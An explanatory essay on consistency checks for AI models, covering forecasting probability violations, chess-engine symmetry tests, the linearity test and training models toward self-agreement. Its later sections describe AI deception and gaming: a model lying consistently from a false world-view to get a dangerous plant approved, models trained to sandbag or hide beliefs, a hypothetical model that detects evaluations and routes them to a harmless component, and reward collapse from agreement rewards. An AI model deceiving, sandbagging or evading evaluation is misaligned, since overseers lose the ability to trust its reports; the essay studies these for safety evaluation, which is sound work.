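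Whether the system will act badly depends on how people use its probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a flood and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of no flood. The chance of a flood then appears to be 60% or 40%, depending on which question the user asked. A company that buys insurance whenever the risk is above 20% will buy it either way, but a town that evacuates above 50% will evacuate or stay depending on the question. It is therefore useful to test whether the conflicting answers lead to different decisions.

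A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a bad decision. An engine that rates every move half a pawn too high still picks the right move. Leela's wrong evaluation did lead to a bad decision, because its rook move to e8 would have allowed White to checkmate. But nobody has traced that mistake to a programming error, and a longer search might have avoided it.

### Does a violation mean the model can't be trusted?

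Fluri and colleagues write that a single counterexample shows a model cannot be trusted to be correct every time. That follows directly, but it is also true of every human expert. Fluri and colleagues make a much stronger claim when they say that failures such as non-monotonic predictions of sports records make any forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 "inherently untrustworthy".

This second conclusion also assumes that a model that contradicts itself about sprint records is unreliable on other subjects. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between consistency and accuracy that give this assumption some support, but the correlations varied greatly from check to check. Research on people gives it less support. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, most of them economists, to estimate several probabilities about screening for prostate cancer. They measured whether each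 person's estimates obeyed Bayes' rule and how close they were to the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report in their review that consistency and accuracy had zero correlation, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

In another of their examples, the inconsistent person is far better informed. One person believes there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. Another believes there is a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it does not. Only the second person breaks the rules of probability. But HIV does cause AIDS, so the first person's total squared error is 1.96 and the second's is about 0.0001. The second person would therefore be the better adviser, despite being inconsistent.

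Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They found 107 articles on whether others can repeatedly take money from someone with circular preferences, and none showed this happening to a real person. They also reviewed 1,036 articles, mostly about people whose preferences reverse depending on how they are asked. Only four tested whether these reversals cost people money, and they found that people soon learned to reduce the reversals or the losses. In one experiment, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading. Arkes and colleagues point out that this lack of evidence does not prove inconsistency is harmless, since few researchers have looked for harm.

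These findings are less reassuring for AI models than for people. The participants in those experiments noticed they were losing money and changed their behaviour. A deployed model may not learn from its losses, so anyone who finds a contradiction could exploit it repeatedly. An attacker can also search for contradictions automatically, as Fluri and colleagues did with their genetic algorithm.

So a violation does not show that a model is useless, and a low violation rate does not make it safe to deploy. Even a rare violation should stop deployment in three situations:

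- The rule is itself a requirement. If a suspect gets bail only after the evaluator adds a crime to the record, the system is treating people unfairly, whichever of the two decisions is wrong.
- One wrong answer could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, and no later safeguard would catch it.
- Somebody with a motive to cause harm could find the inputs that trigger the violation and use them repeatedly.

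Even a low failure rate can mean many mistakes if a system makes many decisions. If one in 10,000 pairs of equivalent inputs gets different answers, at least one answer in 20,000 is wrong. A system that makes a million decisions a day would then make at least 50 mistakes a day, provided that the inputs it receives in use resemble those in the test.

In other cases, a violation should only prompt a review. A chess player using an engine for analysis can let it search longer when a score looks strange. A violation of a soft check may not be an error, and a discrepancy may be too small to change any decision. The developer should look for the cause and test similar inputs to see how far the problem extends.

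A company can also run the check while the system is in use. It could ask a forecaster about both an event and its negation, and pass the case to a person when the two answers would lead to different decisions. This doubles the number of questions and misses any error that leaves the answers consistent, but it keeps the company from acting on a known contradiction before a person has reviewed it.

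Before rejecting a model, the company should consider who would make the decisions instead and, if possible, run the same check on them. The Texas bail judges, for example, would probably also fail a check that required perfect consistency, since they often decided similar cases differently, even if hidden details explain some of the differences.

If the company decides to fix the model, it should measure accuracy as well as violations. Yuan and colleagues also had a language model with no special training reconcile the GPT-5.1 forecasts. It removed every violation they measured, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

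## What a passed check shows

A model can give an event any probability and still pass the negation check, as long as its forecasts that the event will and won't happen add up to 100%. Forecasts of 70% and 30% pass, as do 20% and 80%, but only one such pair matches the ideal forecaster's.

Checking more relations rules out some of these wrong answers, but many still pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. How much an evaluator can learn from a pass depends on the relation, how the evaluator chose the inputs, and whether anyone has tuned the model to pass.

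### Agreement excludes nothing

Corrada-Emmanuel points out that two experts who disagree on a test can't both be completely right, but if they agree on every question, logic alone doesn't rule out any possible result.

Suppose two graders each label ten chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and they differ on three. Exactly one grader is right about each of those three answers, so at least 3 and at most 17 of their 20 labels are correct. The graders therefore can't both be perfect or both be wrong about everything. If they agree on all ten answers, they have the same number of correct labels, which could be anything from 0 to 10.

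How often a single grader used each label doesn't show how accurate the grader was. Corrada-Emmanuel counts 286 possible results for a grader with ten items and two labels. Each result specifies how many items truly belong to each label and how many of those the grader got right. If the grader used one label four times and the other six times, 35 results remain possible, including a perfect score and a score of zero.

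Agreement between two answers can make them more likely to be correct, but only if they don't always share the same mistakes. If two graders are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 90% of the time. A model's answers to a question and to its paraphrase are probably closer to the second case, since both come from the same training.

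By a rough estimate from Cho and colleagues' error counts, an answer in their language-model tests had about a 63% chance of being right before the check and about 66% after passing it.

### How rare violations must be

A clean run of tests does limit how often a model breaks the relation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent random tests all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

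The chance of seeing no violations in *n* tests falls to 5% when the violation rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An evaluator who sees no violations in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 50 tests with no violations, it gives a limit of 6%, and the exact limit is 5.82%.

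When Fluri and colleagues swapped the two sides in 400,000 chess positions, Leela's evaluation never changed by more than 0.75. With 95% confidence, the rate of larger changes is therefore below about one in 133,000 positions.

This result is strong but supports only a narrow claim. Leela produced smaller differences on the same positions. It also produced differences above 0.75 under board transformations, so the clean result for side swaps did not hold for another symmetry of the same game.

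The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but positions from one chess game resemble each other. If the 400,000 positions carried only as much information as 40,000 independent ones, the limit would be ten times higher.

The limit also does not apply to positions that an adversary picks. A random search of 50,000 pawnless boards found no difference above 1, which puts the rate of such differences below 0.006%, but the genetic search found one. The two results are compatible because such boards can be rare and still exist, and an attacker needs only one.

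To show that a model breaks a relation less than once in a million inputs, an evaluator needs about three million tests without a violation. Even this result limits only the violation rate. The error rate could still be anything if the errors are consistent with each other.

### The linearity test

Computer scientists have proved that frequent passes imply a great deal for one relation. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) gave a test for programs meant to compute a linear function.

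The inputs are strings of bits. To add two strings, add each position separately, with 1 + 1 = 0 and no carrying, so 110 + 011 = 101. A linear function looks at a fixed set of positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. Every linear function *f* satisfies

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*).

The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks this equation. This is an ordinary consistency check in which *P* is the condition that the third input is the sum of the other two, and *Q* is the same condition on the outputs.

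If the program passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*, some linear function agrees with it on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of all inputs. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short proof. For each set *S* of positions, let *a*(*S*) be the share of inputs on which the program agrees with the linear function for *S*, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers sum to 1, and the probability of passing is

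½ + ½ Σ *a*(*S*)³.

If the probability of passing is at least 1 − *ε*, the sum of the cubes is at least 1 − 2*ε*. Since the squares sum to 1, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the largest *a*(*S*). So for some *S*, agreement minus disagreement with the corresponding linear function is at least 1 − 2*ε*, which means that the program and that function disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.

Combined with the 3/*n* rule, this means that after 300 clean tests, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the program matches some linear function on at least 99% of inputs, however long the strings are.

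The test does not reveal which linear function the program computes. Suppose the right function depends on positions 1 and 3 of a three-bit string, but the program computes one that depends on positions 1 and 2. The program passes every test but is wrong whenever bits 2 and 3 differ, which is half of all inputs. The test narrows the 256 possible functions on three bits to the 8 linear ones. Identifying the right one requires ground truth, and the correct answers for 100, 010 and 001 are enough. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the linearity test as a preprocessing step, after which further tests can examine which linear function the function is.

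A related method corrects occasional errors by replacing *f*(*x*) with *f*(*y*) + *f*(*x* + *y*) for a random *y*. If the program is within *ε* of a linear function, this gives that function's value with probability at least 1 − 2*ε*, even at inputs where the program's own output is wrong. But if the program is close to the wrong linear function, the correction makes its answers match that wrong function more consistently.

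Similarly, a set of forecasts that obeys all the rules of probability describes a possible view of the world. Judging whether that view is a good one requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

Most consistency checks lack a theorem like this. The linearity test uses random sums to relate every input to every other, but a negation check covers only a question and its negation. A model could therefore pass ten thousand negation checks even if its inflation forecasts were inconsistent with its unemployment forecasts.

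Even the linearity result depends on how the tester draws the inputs. If each bit is 1 with probability 10%, the sum of two random strings has 18% ones on average, so the third input comes from a different distribution than the first two. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests designed for such cases.

### When a system learns the check

All of this assumes that nobody built the system to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues tested what happens when somebody does, using prompts as an easier substitute for training. In one prompt, they instructed the model to write down the opposite question and answer both together. In another, they instructed it to rewrite the question in a standard form first. The table shows the share of sets with strong violations.

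| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

With the negation prompt, GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. Its paraphrase violations rose from 13 sets to 18, and its Bayes violations rose from 30 to 35. Both increases could be chance, and GPT-3.5-turbo's Bayes results improved. So there is little evidence that the prompt worsened results on other checks, but also no sign that it improved consistency in general. The paraphrase prompt did not improve results even on the paraphrase check.

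The negation prompt helps only with negation because it makes GPT-4 work through the same pair of questions in both sessions. The answers therefore match more often, but the prompt adds no information about the events.

Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of correction in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes a related one and gets forecasts for both from an ordinary model. It then finds the prices that the trader in the arbitrage score would move those forecasts to. These prices are consistent with each other, and the system returns the one for the original question.

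The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The corrected forecasts are about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which are as far apart as before. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction to its own output, up to four times.

The method improved GPT-4o-mini's results on the checks it targeted, most of all negation. Targeting negation and paraphrase together improved results on both. But the method did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. This is consistent with the guaranteed gain from a correction, because that gain may be small and may be on the question that the system wrote for itself.

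Yuan and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy most clearly. They trained a language model to revise the GPT-5.1 forecasts using each question, the related questions, the original probabilities and the forecaster's reasoning. The training rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes, closeness to the original forecasts, and consistency about equally. They compared the result with alternatives, including one trained without the consistency reward. The table shows the change from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

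| Method | Brier score | Violations on complements and partitions | Violations on nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, given the forecaster's reasoning and asked for a new forecast | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |

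GPT-5.1's forecasts could become perfectly consistent but worse, or improve while still having almost as many violations on nested events as before, depending on what the researchers gave the model and asked it to do.

The reward for consistency made the trained model much more consistent, but the difference in accuracy between the two versions is well within chance (*p* = 0.70). The forecaster's reasoning mattered far more for accuracy. Without it, most of the gain disappeared, but violations still fell by about 80%, so the loss would have been hard to detect from the violation scores alone.

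### Agreement as a training reward

Developers sometimes go further and reward a model for agreeing with itself. They ask it the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the answers that match it. A model that answers "0" to every math problem would earn the full reward.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this kind of training helps at first. With longer training, the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in a small model trained on competition mathematics. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster than under training on the true answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

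Rewarding agreement sometimes improves accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded systems that look up documents for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions, and their accuracy on trivia questions improved even when consistency was the only reward. This is probably because different wordings retrieve different documents, so an answer that stays the same tends to rest on evidence from several searches. Agreement was informative here because it depended partly on the documents and not only on the model.

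Consistency training can also strengthen a consistent fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), several such methods made models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Training on the model's own answers without selecting the consistent ones left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that the selection caused the increase. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded, became less common with or without selection.

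A contradiction may also have two fixes, only one of them desirable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules predict its behavior. If the model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule, and the model passes the check either way.

### Held-out checks

An evaluator can recover some of the lost value by keeping part of the test out of training. They can ask new questions that follow a relation used in training, to see whether the model learned more than particular answers. A harder test uses new relations to check whether the model learned more than particular rules.

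New questions alone can expose a failure. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies AI judges whose verdict on a whole set of rules should be consistent with their verdicts on each rule. Models fine-tuned on consistent examples tended to do poorly on scenarios they had not seen.

Passing a consistency check is most informative when the model wasn't trained to pass it. Yuan and colleagues' trained model did well on new questions, but its training had rewarded the same three relations that the checks test. In the version trained without that reward, violations still fell by between a third and a half as a by-product of learning to forecast.

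The small forecaster in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* is a similar case. Its developers trained it to forecast, then tested it with the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues. Its average arbitrage score improved by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, but got worse on the negation check. If the evaluators had used only one check, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose.

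Held-out checks become weaker evidence when a developer uses them to choose between models. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which breaks a relation 3% of the time, and runs 100 fresh tests on each. Any one version has less than a 5% chance of passing all 100, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 62%. If the developer picks that version and applies the 3/*n* rule to its score, the confidence level is no longer 95%. The chosen version needs another set of tests that played no part in choosing it.

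Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to make checks harder to overfit in training. A developer could draw a random selection of checks for each question, or have a second model generate checks that it predicts the first will fail. Random selection still draws from a fixed list, which the model being trained could learn. The second model can go beyond that list, but somebody must then confirm that each new check tests a valid relation.

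Consistency checks don't replace ground truth. A few questions with known answers can distinguish forecasters that no consistency check can, just as three known values can distinguish the eight linear functions on three bits. For long-range forecasts, the evaluator can add questions that resolve soon, though a model may be good at those and bad at long-range ones.

### Does consistency show that a model is honest?

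Fluri and colleagues hope consistency tests can help detect lies, because they assume that a model can stay consistent more easily when it tells the truth. They have argued elsewhere that GPT-4 almost certainly failed their tests because it reasoned poorly, not because it had hidden goals. As models reason better, they should make fewer honest mistakes, so a contradiction should become a better sign of lying.

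To see when this argument works, suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is lying about some subject.

| Type of model | Honest model fails a check | Lying model fails a check | Chance of lying after a failure | Chance of lying after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 40% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Strong, but a careless liar | 0.1% | 5% | 34% | 0.95% |
| Strong, and a careful liar | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

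In the second row, a failure is a serious warning, but a single pass changes almost nothing. If the model passed all of 100 independent checks, the chance that it is a careless liar would fall below 0.01%. The chance that it is a careful liar would stay at 1% however many checks it passed.

So the argument works only if honest mistakes become rare faster than slips by lying models. That is plausible if a model must improvise a separate lie for each question, but less plausible if it works out what would be true in some false version of the world and answers from there. For example, if a model is trying to get a company to approve a dangerous plant, it can assume that the plant is safe and derive every answer from that. Its probabilities will add up, because the rules of probability hold in a false world too. It can be consistent and still wrong, like the program that computes the wrong linear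 function.

The right relation can still catch some liars. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hide things. One underperforms on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in any other language, so comparing its answers to each question and its translation should expose it. A model that underperformed in every language would pass this check. Another of their models believes that the user is a woman but denies having any information about the user's gender. It would probably give the same denial to every paraphrase of the direct question. But when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses feminine word endings. A check that compares the model's denials with its translations could find the contradiction, but the evaluator would need to see the pattern repeatedly, because a single translation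 might be a guess.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *The limits of black box evaluations: two hypotheticals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical model that detects evaluation inputs and sends them to a separate component, which produces the harmless answers the evaluator sees. The test results then describe that component, not the model's behaviour in use. The 3/*n* limit also fails, because the evaluator has sampled from the wrong population.

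Consistency checks are somewhat harder for a model to recognise as tests, because each question goes to a fresh session and can look like an ordinary request. The contradiction appears only when the evaluator compares the answers. To make the questions look ordinary, an evaluator can pair each real user request with one related question. Questions about odd combinations of events are easier to recognise as tests, as are published question sets that may have ended up in the training data.

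The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objects more generally to behavioural tests for deception. An evaluator checking for deception must outwit a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Preventing deception from arising in training may be easier, because it need not involve outwitting such a model. Hubinger worries that if passing a behavioural test became the accepted standard of safety, developers would have little reason to do the work that makes models honest. He would rather judge how well developers understand what kind of model their training produced and why. He accepts behavioural tests as a supplement to this, and thinks they work better for measuring abilities, because a model would find it hard to hide an ability that its developers are training it to use.

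Fluri and colleagues partly agree, and defend consistency checks mainly by arguing that they work now. Hubinger concedes that nobody knows how a developer could prove that it understands a model.

Methods that look inside models are not yet a reliable substitute. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. When a prompt told models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On models the researchers had trained to lie, the three detectors that use internal activity or answer probabilities dropped to a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth, which reads the model's written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many detectors also fail when a model plays a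 character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

Cooney and colleagues identify a problem with lie detectors that also affects consistency checks. To measure how often lying models fail a check, researchers need a model they know is lying, and establishing that is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore study only liars that somebody can catch in at least one setting. The value of a pass depends on how often a careful liar would fail the check, and that remains unknown.
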